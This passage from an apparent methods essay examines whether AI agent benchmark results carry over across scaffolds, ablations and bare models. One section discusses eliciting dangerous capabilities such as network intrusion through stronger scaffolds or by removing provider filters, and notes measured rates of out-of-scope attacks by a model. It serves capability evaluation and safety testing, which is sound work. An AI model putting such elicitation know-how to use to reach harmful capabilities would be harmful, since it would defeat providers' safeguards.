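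Retrying takes more attempts per solved problem when the remaining problems are the hard ones. *The Retry Tax* (2026) warns that retrying the same task can raise the cost per completion. In the GPT-5 Pro example, the first run made eight attempts per solved problem. Even if a perfect checker had limited the second run to the 42 unsolved problems, the two runs together would have made more than 11 attempts per solved problem.

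### Baselines with the same budget

The remedy is to give the simpler system a comparable budget. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) compared three elaborate agents with much simpler methods on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. One method called the model up to five times until its code passed the example tests. "Warming" did the same while gradually increasing the randomness of the replies, and "escalation" started with a cheap model and moved to a more expensive one after each failure.

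Warming was about as accurate as the best elaborate agents. Two of them cost over 50% more, and the third cost over 50 times more. The agents' developers had credited planning, reflection or debugging for the gains, but hadn't compared their designs with simple retries. Kapoor and colleagues left open whether such techniques would help on harder tasks. The models and the benchmark are now old, so the results don't show that today's scaffolds are wasteful. A simple retry baseline is still worth including, especially since coding scaffolds with similar success rates can differ so much in token use.

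A fair baseline for the co-mathematician would give Gemini 3.1 Pro several long runs in Epoch's scaffold, at the same total cost, and use one more model call to choose the answer. If that also reached 48%, the coordinators and reviewers would have added nothing beyond the effect of the extra spending. If it stayed near 19%, most of the improvement would be due to their design, along with the literature search and Deep Think.

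In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom give every model the same budget of $300 per problem. Their benchmark has 68 problems that were still open in August 2026. The models have to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3%).

Lean is close to the perfect checker in the example, and anyone with a formal statement of a problem can use it with a bare model and a short script to get much of the benefit of repeated attempts. Informal proofs are harder to check. Zheng and colleagues point out that an expert may need days to verify a 20-page attempt that a system wrote in minutes. The owner of the invoicing firm is in between. Bank records can confirm which invoices are unpaid, but no comparable test can pick the best of five reminders to a customer who disputes the bill.

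## Choosing the target deployment and what may be inferred about it

The owner of the invoicing firm and a company deciding whether to release a model could need different answers from the same agent study. The owner wants to know how often reminders will go to the right customers. The company also wants to know what a hostile customer could do with the model after building better software around it. Evidence for one question may be of little use for the other, so a reader has to choose a target deployment before asking whether a finding transfers to it. Researchers in education, medicine and political science have faced similar choices for decades, and their theories help identify the assumptions behind such an inference.

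### Units, treatments, observations and settings

*Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference* (Shadish, Cook and Campbell, 2002) builds on a scheme by Lee Cronbach, whose generalizability theory Hardy and colleagues applied to HAL. Cronbach divided an experiment into units, treatments, observations and settings. In his notation, lower-case "utos" stands for the instances the researchers studied, and capital "UTOS" for the domain they asked about. UTOS with a star in front covers units, treatments, outcomes and settings they did not observe.

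In METR's comparison of Claude Code with a simple loop, the units were tasks, the treatments were the two scaffolds, and the observations were successes and failures. The setting included the model, the token budget and the absence of a user. METR's question was about work that AI systems do on their own. That domain excludes both a bare model and a programmer talking to Claude Code, so both belong under the starred label.

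In *External Validity*, Findley, Kikuta and Denly (2021) distinguish *generalizability*, an inference from a sample to the population it came from, from *transportability*, an inference to a different population. Hardy and colleagues estimated how well a ranking would hold in other scaffolds of the kind on HAL, which is a question of generalizability. Whether the ranking holds for bare models is a question of transportability, which generally poses more empirical problems.

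Whether the scaffold counts as treatment or setting depends on the claim:

| Claim | Treatment | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Model A solves more tasks than model B | Choice of model | Scaffold, tools, provider |
| Long-term memory raises success on long tasks | Memory component | Model, rest of the scaffold, provider |
| This product finds more late invoices than the firm's old script | Model and scaffold together | The firm's records and staff |

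If the scaffold is part of the setting, a reader can ask whether model A's lead holds in another scaffold. If the scaffold is the treatment, a deployment without it lacks the thing under study. For example, a product without memory can't get the benefit of memory, however well the researchers measured it. Findley and colleagues stress that validity is a property of inferences rather than study designs, so the same set of runs may support one row of the table but not another.

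### Five principles of generalization

The textbook way to generalize is to draw a random sample from a known population. But Shadish and colleagues note that researchers usually have no complete list of possible treatments to sample from, and nobody has a complete list of scaffolds either. They argue that scientists in practice rely on five principles, all of which apply to agent studies:

- *Surface similarity* means comparing visible features. A script with one command-line tool resembles mini-swe-agent, so results from mini-swe-agent are a natural starting point. Appearances can mislead, though, since on ARC-AGI-3 a short script that returns the model's earlier reasoning has more in common with the Provider Adapter than with the Standard harness.
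- *Ruling out irrelevancies* means finding differences that don't change the result. GLM-5.3 did about equally well on the repaired SWE-bench Pro tasks with or without separate file tools, so those tools seem irrelevant to its success there.
- *Making discriminations* means finding differences that do limit a result, such as the missing file-reading tool that tripped up Qwen3.8-27B in Goose.
- *Interpolation and extrapolation* mean estimating values between or beyond those tested. A guess about a context window of 100,000 tokens lies inside the range that Lewis tested, but a guess about a model with no loop at all lies outside any range of scaffolds.
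- *Causal explanation* means working out why the result occurred. Once the ComtradeBench developers knew that their scaffold removed the duplicates, they had no reason to expect the same performance from a model working without it.

Applying findings about scaffolded agents to a bare model usually has to rely mainly on causal explanation, because the two differ on the surface and the other principles depend on having tested something similar.

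### Reweighting a result for a different mix of tasks

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complain that most writing on the subject lists threats, meaning reasons why a result might not carry over. They set out to state the assumptions under which it would. In their simplest example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles, measure the effect in each age group, and want to know the effect in New York, where people are older. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the answer is

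P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z)

Here x is the treatment, y the outcome and z the age group. The star marks New York, and do(x) means that the experimenters assigned the treatment instead of observing who chose it. The formula multiplies the result for each age group in Los Angeles by that group's share of New York's population, then adds up the products.

In an agent study, z can be the type of task. Suppose an agent solves 90% of short tasks and 40% of long ones. On an even mix, its success rate is

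0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 40% = 65%

A firm in which four in five tasks are short should expect

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%

The agent is the same in both cases. If the researchers publish only the 65%, the firm can't work out its own figure.

Tasks have to be grouped by whatever affects success. Pearl and Bareinboim give an example in which people are grouped by language proficiency instead of age, with which it is merely associated. If New Yorkers acquire their language skills earlier, people with equal skills in the two cities have different ages and may respond differently to the treatment. Similarly, researchers might group tasks by the length of the request when success depends on the number of steps. "Find the overdue invoices and email the customers" is a short request for a long job. Suppose every short request in the study was a short job, but half of the firm's short requests are long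 jobs. The agent would then succeed on 65% of the firm's short requests, and its overall rate would be 0.8 × 65% + 0.2 × 40% = 60%, instead of the predicted 80%.

The study must also have included every type of task that matters in the target. *Transportability Analyses in Comparative Effectiveness Research*, a set of principles for medical studies, describes a feasibility assessment that checks for this overlap before anyone calculates an estimate. If a tenth of the firm's tasks involve scanned letters and the study had none, the study provides no success rate for that part of the sum.

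### Why reweighting can't predict the effect of removing memory

The formula allows the mix of tasks to change but assumes that the success rate for each type stays the same. Removing an agent's memory can change those rates. Without its stored notes, the agent might still solve 90% of short tasks but only 10% of long ones. It would then succeed on 50% of an even mix and 74% of the firm's mix, while the formula, using the old rates, would still predict 65% and 80%. We can't infer the new 10% from the old rates of 90% and 40%. Changing the weights can't correct the prediction for long tasks either, because any weighted average of the old rates lies between 40% and 90%.

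Pearl and Bareinboim show this with *selection diagrams*, in which arrows run from causes to effects and an extra marker points to each variable whose mechanism may differ between the two populations. When only the mix of tasks differs, the marker points to task type. When the deployment loses its memory, a marker points to success itself, and the formula no longer applies. If a researcher has no reason to think the populations share any mechanism, every variable needs a marker, and the study provides no information about the target.

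An inference can sometimes go through the mechanism instead. In another of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples, a drug works partly through a measurable marker of disease, and the two populations differ in how that marker responds. The remedy is to weight the results by how often each level of the marker occurs in the target population. For the agent, the marker could be whether the prompt contains the facts needed for the next step. Suppose that the agent solves 45% of long tasks when the facts are there and 5% when they are missing, and that memory keeps them there in seven tasks out of eight. This gives the original rate:

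0.875 × 45% + 0.125 × 5% = 40%

If the facts would be present in only one task in eight without memory, the expected rate is

0.125 × 45% + 0.875 × 5% = 10%

This calculation requires measuring how often the facts are present without memory. It also assumes that memory affects success in no other way, and that tasks with missing facts aren't harder for some other reason. But long, messy tasks are probably both harder and more likely to have missing facts. An ablation that removes the memory would avoid these assumptions.

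### Three purposes and the configurations they need

A test meant to predict typical use should run the product as people run it, with its default settings and their mix of tasks. If people call the model directly, the test should too. It should also vary the wording of requests. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, reports that trivial changes such as extra spaces or reordered examples have moved accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. That figure is extreme, but it shows why one carefully worded prompt is a poor substitute for the varied prompts that many users write.

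The people who build a scaffold may also get better results from it than ordinary users do. Shadish and colleagues describe similar gaps between experiments and public policy. After research found benefits from smaller classes, Tennessee and California introduced them statewide, which required many new teachers and classrooms. Some of the teachers may have been less qualified than those in the experiment, and some of the classrooms were trailers. A developer who tests an invoicing agent on tidy accounts, with an engineer watching for errors, creates a similar gap between the test and ordinary use.

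Comparing models requires a different set-up, in which every model gets the same scaffold or the same range of scaffolds. A commercial product is a poor choice of scaffold because its maker has usually tuned it for the company's own model. Zhu and colleagues point out that running a competitor's model in such a product measures how well that model works in software designed for another. They recommend a neutral scaffold in a controlled environment. They compare this test to a written examination and say that a candidate who fails it is unlikely to succeed in practice. That claim is too strong when the scaffold causes the failure. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 showed that a low score in a neutral scaffold can be a poor predictor of performance for a customer who uses a different scaffold.

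Estimating what a determined user could elicit calls for the strongest configuration that testers can put together, with good tools, a generous budget and repeated attempts. The relevant figure is the best result across scaffolds rather than the average:

U(M) = max over H of B(M, H)

Here B(M, H) is the score of model M in scaffold H, where H can be any scaffold the user could build. Testers can try only some of these scaffolds, so even a precisely measured best score is a lower bound on U(M), although people often call this upper-bound testing. Chance can also inflate the best of many measured scores, so testers should retest the top-scoring configuration on new tasks.

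The experiment in which Zhang and colleagues varied models and scaffolds together shows how the purpose determines which score matters. These are the percentages of 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks that each combination solved, averaged over two runs:

| Model | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

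None of the table's columns describes a bare model, since even the minimal scaffold allows up to 50 steps with tools. A developer who uses GLM-5.1 in such a loop for similar work should start from 52.5%, not 65.5%. GPT-5.4 leads GLM-5.1 by 2.5 points in the minimal scaffold and trails it by 2 points in the full one. Differences that small could easily be chance, so the table gives little reason to prefer either model. Someone worried about what users could get out of GLM-5.1 should start from 65.5%, which a better scaffold might raise.

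### Failure in a thin wrapper is no assurance of safety

A model may complete a harmful task, such as breaking into a computer network, inside a laboratory's elaborate agent but fail when given only a single prompt or a basic chat wrapper. The finding then hasn't transferred to the simpler setup, which is useful to know for ordinary chat. But this doesn't show that the model is safe to release, because users may be able to rebuild the scaffolding that the wrapper lacks.

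How much they can add depends on their access. Someone with an API key can write a short tool loop. Someone with the model's weights can also retrain it and remove the provider's filters. Even in a chat product without tools, a patient user can run the model's commands by hand and paste the results back. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the same models scored 8.5 to 13 points higher with the full scaffold than with the minimal one. These were coding tasks, so the gains aren't estimates for dangerous work, but they show that a result in a simple scaffold can fall well short of what the model can do.

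The same caution applies to propensities. OpenAI measured a much lower rate of out-of-scope attacks with a production scaffold. That rate may be right for customers of that product, but it does not show that the rate would be low for a customer who calls the model through an API with different instructions and tools. A low rate in a protective scaffold is reassuring only to the extent that the provider can keep that scaffold in place.

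A test before release also can't cover scaffolds that don't exist yet. Findley and colleagues add time and mechanisms to Cronbach's four elements, and note that nobody can verify an inference about the future at the time of the study. A company that relies on a model's failure in today's best scaffold therefore needs a margin of safety and a plan to repeat the test. The opposite mistake is to treat an upper-bound result as a forecast of everyday use. If an attack took experts, special tools and fifty attempts, its success shows that the behaviour is possible, but is little evidence of how often a chat user will meet it.

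### What a study has to disclose

In the late 1990s, a laboratory in Boston reported that the drug Endostatin shrank tumours. According to Shadish and colleagues, other researchers couldn't reproduce this, even with samples shipped from Boston, until they visited the laboratory and learned how to store, handle and inject the drug. One observer called this the "in-our-hands" phenomenon, in which even the discoverers don't know which details matter. A scaffold has many such details, and an agent's developers may never think to mention, for example, that their parser accepts a stray comma.

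Zhu and colleagues list the places where such details enter an agent's score. They want evaluators to standardise these layers, but the list also works as a guide to what a report should disclose:

| What to disclose | What can differ | What a reader can judge from it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Provider, content filter, inference engine, decoding settings | Whether the target calls the model in the same way |
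| Prompts and planning | Output format only, or worked examples and a planning procedure too | Which instructions a thin wrapper would have to supply |
| Memory | Format of the history, what the software drops or retrieves | Which earlier facts the model could use |
| Tools | Names, parameter types, treatment of malformed calls | Whether software repaired errors that would stop a simpler loop |
| Environment | Live websites or saved copies | Whether the conditions still exist |
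| Scoring | Definition of success, steps, tokens, time | Whether "success" means what the reader needs |

A short entry in this table can cover very different set-ups. The prompt in BFCL, a benchmark of tool use, has about 200 words and only sets an output format. The prompt in smolagents, a general agent library, has about 2,000 words and includes worked examples and instructions for replanning. OpenAI's API rejects one type of tool parameter that Google's software accepts, so a developer may have to redefine a tool before moving it from Google's software to OpenAI's API. Even an identical set-up can score differently later if it uses live websites. When researchers saved copies of the web pages behind BrowseComp, a browsing benchmark, they found that a substantial portion of the original answers had changed or become inaccessible.

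The harness card that Zhang and colleagues propose includes much of the same information in seven layers: execution, tools, context, scheduling, observability, verification and governance. Governance includes permissions, limits on side effects and the points at which a person has to approve an action. The office-agent studies show why readers need these details. To judge whether findings transfer, it would also help to have success rates for each type of task, which make reweighting possible, and a list of the decisions the scaffold takes over, which a bare model would have to make itself.

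Zhu and colleagues want researchers to share one scaffold. Zhang and colleagues accept this as one valid kind of comparison, but warn that any standard scaffold will suit some models better than others. Neither approach would by itself show what happens in a single call. Zhu and colleagues deny that single responses can measure agentic capability, which they say appears only through a sequence of decisions, results and recoveries from error. If they are right, a bare model can at most show related abilities, such as choosing a sensible first step.

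Poor reporting on this point is common outside AI too. Findley and colleagues examined more than 1,000 articles from 12 social science journals. About 65% mentioned external validity at least indirectly, but very few had a section devoted to it.

### Scaffolds that are secret, short-lived and numerous

Companies can disclose much of the useful information about their scaffolds without publishing source code. Full publication is unlikely, since companies may consider the scaffolds trade secrets and Zhang and colleagues expect vendors to keep competing on this software. But a company can state that its agent retries failed requests three times, or that it summarises the conversation when the context window is half full. It can also run the model in a simple public loop on the same tasks and publish both scores, which would show outsiders how much the private software adds without revealing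 how it works. If a company discloses neither, its score still supports a claim about that version of the product, but gives little basis for predicting how other deployments will perform. Even with disclosure, a company can pick whichever scaffold makes its model look best, a problem that Zhang and colleagues leave open.

Frequent updates are a stronger argument against relying on old scores than against disclosure. If a product changes every week, readers need to know which week's version produced the result. Zhu and colleagues suggest numbering releases of the evaluation framework, tying each score to a release, and not comparing scores directly across releases. MLPerf, a set of hardware benchmarks, already works this way. A company could also rerun a small fixed set of tasks after each update, both in its product and in an unchanged simple loop. A drop in both would point to the model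 or its provider, while a drop in the product alone would point to the scaffold. Explanations tend to stay useful longer than scores. For example, knowing why discarding a model's reasoning hurts performance on long games will probably still be useful when the 62.7% figure is out of date.

A firm that wants to predict its own results needs to test only its own configuration. For broader claims, testing every possible scaffold would be difficult, because even ten components that can each be on or off give 1,024 combinations. When random sampling isn't possible, Shadish and colleagues recommend deliberately choosing typical cases or very different ones. A result that holds in a bare loop, a commercial product and a team of subagents deserves more trust than one that holds in three similar loops. Researchers also have to judge which differences could plausibly matter, and they can be wrong.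 Doctors long dismissed bacteria as a cause of stomach ulcers because they assumed stomach acid would kill the bacteria.

The objection is strongest when a test is meant to set an upper bound on capability. Testing a few varied scaffolds can give a fair idea of typical performance, but the best scaffold may be one that nobody tried. More testing can raise the lower bound on what users could elicit, and limiting access to the model can narrow the range of scaffolds they could build, but neither proves that a capability is absent.

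## Testing transfer by removing and recombining scaffold parts

If a researcher can run the baseline deployment, the most direct test of transfer is to give it the agent's tasks and compare the results. Taking the scaffold apart helps explain why the results differ and shows what someone would have to add to a thin wrapper to match the agent. If researchers only take the scaffold apart and estimate the bare model's score by subtracting each part's contribution from the agent's score, the estimate can be badly wrong.

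Take an invented version of the invoicing agent. It drafts reminders, and a run succeeds if every late customer gets a correct one and nobody else gets any. The month's invoices and bank statement are always in the prompt, so a bare model can attempt the task too. The scaffold adds tools for searching older bank records and a memory of notes from earlier months. These are the success rates with and without each part:

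| | No memory | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 30% | 33% |
| Tools | 45% | 70% |

Each cell is also a possible deployment. The 30% belongs to a single API call, and the 45% to a simple tool loop.

### A procedure for testing one claim

1. State the claim, the target and the margin before running anything. Here the claim is that the model drafts the right reminders about as often in a single call as in the agent, where "about as often" means within 5 percentage points.
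2. List the scaffold's parts and the decisions each one makes. Besides tools and memory, the invoicing agent has a system prompt, a parser, a retry rule and a step limit.
3. Run the target on the agent's tasks. This gives the 30%, and the claim fails by a wide margin.
4. Remove parts in steps, with the tasks, model version and scoring held fixed. This gives the 45% and the 33%.
5. Repeat the runs with several models.
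6. Report success, cost and types of failure for every configuration.

Step 3 is sometimes impossible, for instance when the target product doesn't exist yet. The researcher can then run the closest available configuration and report how it differs from the target. If the task makes no sense without the scaffold, the researcher has to change the claim, which is why this example is about drafting reminders and not sending them.

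In step 4, it is easy to change more than one thing. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a comparison with and without memory doesn't isolate the effect of memory if the prompt, token budget or scoring also changes. Removing a tool also frees space in the prompt, because tool descriptions use tokens before the agent starts work. A single call also uses fewer tokens than an agent, so a claim about the agent's design needs an extra baseline with an equal token budget. For memory, the same source recommends at least three conditions. In the invoicing example, these could be no notes, the raw record of earlier months, and the notes the agent distilled from that record. If the raw record works as well as the notes, the benefit comes from having the information rather than from how the agent summarises it.

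Running a script without a language model is an easy way to check whether a result depends on the model's decisions. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026), the audit of ComtradeBench, recommends first running a few fixed rules, such as always retrying or always skipping. In one of its follow-up experiments, a request quota that tightened partway through a run lowered the scores of all three models. A script that always retried lost 0.096, more than any of the models, so most of the loss came from the quota's limit on requests rather than the models' decisions.

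Step 5 matters because a scaffold part can help one model and hurt another. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested five parts on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. Adding a self-review step to a scaffold with tools lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1 and raised the 70B version's score by the same amount. Each figure comes from one run of 100 questions. Over ten runs, the smaller model's loss was 0.040, and nobody has repeated the larger model's gain.

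When many models are tested in many scaffolds, a simple formula can identify unusual combinations. Yao and colleagues predict each Harness-Bench score by adding the model's average to the scaffold's average and subtracting the overall average. For Qwen3.8-27B in Goose, their published scores give an expected score of 52.8 + 62.5 − 65.0 = 50.3. The actual score was 25.9, which is 24.4 points lower. A researcher who removed parts of Goose and tested the results only with Qwen would have learned mostly about this mismatch.

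### Why the losses don't add up

Most ablation studies start from the full system and remove one part at a time. In the invoicing example, removing the tools lowers success from 70% to 33%, a loss of 37 points. Removing only the memory lowers it to 45%, a loss of 25. Together these losses total 62 points, which would leave the bare model at 8%, but it actually succeeds 30% of the time.

The sum is too large because it counts a shared benefit twice. Suppose a note in memory records that HL Trading pays Harlow's bills. The note is most useful when the model can search the older bank records for payments from HL Trading, and the search is most useful when the note supplies that name. Removing either one also removes the benefit of using them together.

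The *interaction* measures this shared benefit. It is the amount by which the full system differs from what the separate gains would predict:

interaction = both − tools only − memory only + neither

70 − 45 − 33 + 30 = 22 points

Adding each part separately to the bare model gives the opposite error. Tools alone add 15 points and memory alone adds 3, and their total of 18 is 22 points short of the real gain.

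Published ablations often report only the effect of removing one part at a time. *Living-Harness Is an Interactive-Agent Evolver* (2026) reports an average score of 83.1 for its full agent, and drops of 9.7, 5.8 and 3.6 points when three parts are removed or replaced one at a time. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) uses the same design with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and treats the consistent drops as its main evidence that each part contributes. Such drops are reasonable evidence that a part helps when all the others are present, but they don't show how the model would do without any of the parts. Subtracting all three drops from Living-Harness's score gives 64.0, but its actual score without those parts could be well above or below that.

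Interactions can also be negative when parts substitute for each other. In an extreme case, ClawsBench, Li and colleagues varied two kinds of guidance for office agents. In OpenClaw, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on 0% of ordinary tasks without guidance and 56% with both kinds. The interaction was −60 points, so either kind alone gave about 58%. Removing one at a time would have made both look unimportant, although removing both eliminated every success. Li and colleagues suggest that the harder tasks set a ceiling on success. Both kinds of guidance also tell the agent how to reach the office services, so having one makes the other partly redundant.

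### A complete experiment with three parts

In *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization*, Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2 with every combination of three scaffold parts, including none (a *full factorial design*). The task was to translate 400 graduate-level theorems from English into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, without proving them. The three parts were a smaller model trained for such translation, a search tool for looking up definitions, and the Lean compiler, which reports errors. A translation counted as faithful if it compiled and two language models agreed that it meant the same as the original.

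| Parts available | Compiles | Faithful |
|---|---|---|
| None (single call) | 26.25% | 19.75% |
| Translator | 30.25% | 24.50% |
| Search | 45.50% | 33.00% |
| Translator and search | 50.00% | 36.00% |
| Compiler | 91.50% | 61.25% |
| Compiler and translator | 93.50% | 58.75% |
| Compiler and search | 87.25% | 62.00% |
| All three | 89.50% | 60.50% |

Removing only the compiler from the full agent lowers its score by 24.5 points, and removing only search lowers it by 1.75. Removing only the translator raises it by 1.5. These changes add up to a loss of 24.75 points, but the full agent scores 40.75 points higher than the single call. The single removals understate the total here because search and the compiler overlap. Search adds an average of 12.4 points without the compiler and only 1.2 with it, an interaction of −11.1 after rounding. Both use the same installed copy of Lean's mathematical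 library, so the compiler's error messages can reveal much of what a search would find.

In the table, a loop with only the compiler did about as well as the full agent, so a developer with a thin wrapper could probably leave out the other two parts. But a finding about the full agent would be a very poor guide to a single call.

The two columns show why it helps to report types of failure. With a single call, most failed translations don't compile, and only 6.5% of all translations compile without being judged faithful. With the compiler, that share is 30.25%. So although success tripled, someone who checks only whether the code compiles would accept far more wrong translations. Similar success rates can also hide differences in tool use. On the 384 theorems with complete logs, adding search alongside the compiler reduced compiler calls from 1,496 to 1,050 but added 1,726 searches, for almost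 the same success rate.

The bare model lacked tools and also had only a single call, while the other configurations ran in a loop with many steps. Part of the gain from any one tool may therefore come from the chance to try again. Testing a loop without tools, in which the model reviews its own draft, would have separated the effect of the tools from the effect of the extra steps.

The experiment also tested the parts separately on only one of its three models. The other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, ran only as single calls with no parts or with all three parts. Both produced faithful translations about 28% of the time in single calls and 65.5% with the full set. Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues conclude that the compiler's dominance does not depend on the model. The results do show that the full set helps all three models, but they don't show which part is responsible in these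 two.

### Dividing the gain with Shapley values

When parts interact, how much each one contributes depends on the order in which they are added. In the invoicing example, if tools come first, they add 15 points and memory then adds 25. If memory comes first, it adds 3 points and tools then add 37. *OpenVLHarness* (2026), which tests an agent for visual tasks, adds its parts in one fixed order and treats each gain as the value of the new part, though a different order could have given different values.

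The *Shapley value*, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, averages a part's contribution over all possible orders:

tools: (15 + 37) / 2 = 26 points

memory: (3 + 25) / 2 = 14 points

The two shares add up to the full gain of 40. This is a fair way to divide credit, and researchers have used it for agents since at least 2025, when *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* applied it to modules for planning, reasoning, action and reflection.

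Calculating the shares is no substitute for running the target. The calculation already uses the bare model's 30% rate, so subtracting both shares from 70% only returns that number. The shares are also wrong for deployments with some of the parts. For a simple tool loop, adding the tools' share to the bare model's rate gives 30 + 26 = 56%, but the measured rate is 45%. In the Lean experiment, the shares are 32.5 points for the compiler, 7.0 for search and 1.2 for the translator, but adding only search to a single call would gain 13.25 points, almost twice search's share.

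The interaction can't replace the measurement either, because a forecast needs an actual success rate, and the interaction and the shares only describe differences between configurations. If all four success rates in the invoicing example were 20 points lower, the interaction would still be 22 and the shares would still be 26 and 14, but the bare model would succeed only 10% of the time.

Exact Shapley values require testing every combination of parts, which means 32 configurations for five parts. A smaller plan tests the bare model, the full system, each part added alone and each part removed alone. This takes 12 configurations for five parts and 22 for ten. It measures the bare model directly, and a large difference between the gain from adding a part alone and the loss from removing it suggests that the part interacts with others. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* argues that a series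 of single-part comparisons is usually enough to find the first unsupported attribution. That is sensible advice for debugging a claim about a part, but a claim about the bare model still requires the bare model's score.

### Showing that two configurations are equivalent

Suppose the researcher finds that success in a single call was 33% with memory and 30% without, and wants to claim that memory makes no practical difference there. With 100 separate runs for each condition, the 90% confidence interval for the difference is about −8 to +14 percentage points. As in METR's comparison of coding agents, the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the two conditions are equivalent.

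An *equivalence test* assumes that the difference is at least as large as the margin, rather than zero, and checks whether the data rule that out. With a margin of 5 points, one test checks that the difference is above −5 and another that it is below +5. Both succeed at the 5% level if the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −5 and +5.

The number of runs needed for each configuration is approximately

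n = 2p(1 − p) × (1.645 + 1.282)² / m²

Here p is the success rate and m is the margin. The value 1.645 allows a 5% chance of declaring equivalence when the true difference is as large as the margin. The value 1.282 gives 80% power, meaning that two truly equal configurations pass the test 80% of the time. With p = 0.5 and m = 0.05,

n = 0.5 × 8.57 / 0.0025 ≈ 1,700

So the comparison takes about 3,400 runs in total, assuming no true difference. If memory really adds 3 points, the true difference is only 2 points inside the margin, and the researcher needs about 6,700 runs per configuration. Narrower margins also require more runs. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) preregistered a margin of ±2 points for comparing scaffolds on safety benchmarks. The same formula gives about 10,700 runs per configuration for that margin, and the paper's main experiment had about 15,000.

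Running both configurations on the same tasks lowers these numbers. Easy tasks tend to succeed in both and hard tasks tend to fail in both, so only the tasks whose outcome changes add noise to the comparison. If d is the share of tasks that succeed in one configuration and fail in the other, and there is no true difference, the number of tasks needed is

n = d × (1.645 + 1.282)² / m²

If the outcome differs between configurations on 20% of tasks, about 690 tasks are enough for a 5-point margin, each run once in each configuration. If it differs on 10%, about 340 are enough. Pairing doesn't help if the two configurations' outcomes are unrelated. At a success rate of 50%, they would then differ on half of the tasks, and the number required would again be 1,700.

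Many agent benchmarks have only about 50 tasks. Suppose ten of them change outcome between two versions of an agent, five in each direction. The two scores are identical, but the 90% interval for the difference still runs from about −10 to +10 points. With 50 tasks, a test for equivalence within 5 points can succeed only if at most two outcomes change, and the approximation behind the test is poor with so few changes. If 20% of outcomes change, 50 tasks can support a claim of equivalence only within about 19 points. Ablations often use even smaller sets. *WorldLines* (2026), which tests household agents, compares versions of its memory system on 62 questions and has a further planning test with 21 samples, so each sample in that test is worth almost 5 points.

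Repeating the same tasks helps less than adding new ones if the claim is about a whole kind of work. In a pilot for ClawsBench, Li and colleagues found that results from repeated runs of the same task had a correlation of 0.48. At that value, 100 runs, five on each of 20 tasks, give about as much information as 34 runs on different tasks. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's 63% success rate is correspondingly wide, from 42% to 82%. More repeats work well when the claim is only about the tasks tested, such as when a firm wants to know how its own system handles its 20 standard jobs.

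The average change across models can also pass an equivalence test while individual models change a great deal. On the same questions about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), one of Gringras's scaffolds lowered Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, an average change of 1 point. A developer who uses one model needs to test that model separately, which takes the full sample size again.

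### When removing a part breaks the rest

Removing a part can hurt performance for reasons unrelated to the part's function. Suppose the invoicing agent's system prompt includes the instruction "Search the bank records before you answer". If the researcher removes the tools but not that sentence, the model may reply that it has no access to the records, even though it could have drafted the reminders from the statement in the prompt. The 30% would then partly reflect the effect of an instruction the model couldn't follow.

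Liu's experiment had a fault of this kind, because the instructions for tools also contained the command for submitting an answer. Every configuration without tools therefore lacked that command, and all 16 scored below 0.1 with the smaller Llama model. Tools had a Shapley value of 0.177, far above any other part, but Liu acknowledges that this includes the benefit of being able to submit an answer properly. The bare model's score of 0.047 is therefore a poor estimate of how well it answers such questions. Instructing the bare model to end with its answer would have made the test fairer.

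Sometimes the dependence is built into the design. *MemPlan* (2026) describes an agent for text-based games that passes its goals to a separate planning program. Placeholders stand for objects that the agent needs but hasn't found yet. Without them, the planning program can't represent those objects, so the rest of the system fails. The placeholders are therefore necessary in that design, but a model working without the planning program might not need them, since it could simply write "look for a key".

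Scaffolds can also break a prompt by adding model calls. One of Gringras's scaffolds splits each multiple-choice safety question among several calls and usually drops the answer options. Those calls then answer an open question, and a final call has to turn their replies into a choice. If a model's safety score falls in this scaffold, the missing options could be the cause as much as any change in the model's behavior. Reading the exact text that reaches the model in a few runs of each configuration would reveal most of these problems before they affect thousands of runs.

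### Wrappers that nobody tuned

Developers may put far more work into improving an agent than into improving the baseline. Li and colleagues based the ten rules in their meta prompt on 1,200 pilot runs, and refined their guidance on the same tasks that they later used to measure its effect. They warn that the measured improvement is therefore an upper limit on what to expect for new tasks. They did no such tuning for their agents without guidance. In *OpenVLHarness*, the version with tools but no memory gets raw tool output and minimal tool descriptions. A developer building a simple tool loop would probably write better descriptions, so results from that version may understate what a thin wrapper can do.

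Small changes in prompt wording can change the conclusions. When Liu rewrote the prompts in three styles without changing their meaning, tools alone beat all five scaffold parts combined each time, but the order of the six tested configurations changed considerably. A ranking based on one set of prompts therefore deserves little trust.

Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues used the same core prompt everywhere, which keeps the effect of a better prompt from being mistaken for the effect of a tool. However, instructions that suit an agent may not suit a single call. A fixed prompt is better for measuring what a part adds, but forecasting what a competent developer would get from the bare model calls for a tuned one. For the invoicing claim, the researcher should therefore tune the single call's prompt too, for example by asking the model to compare each due date with today's date. She should do this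 on practice tasks and keep the test tasks for the final comparison.

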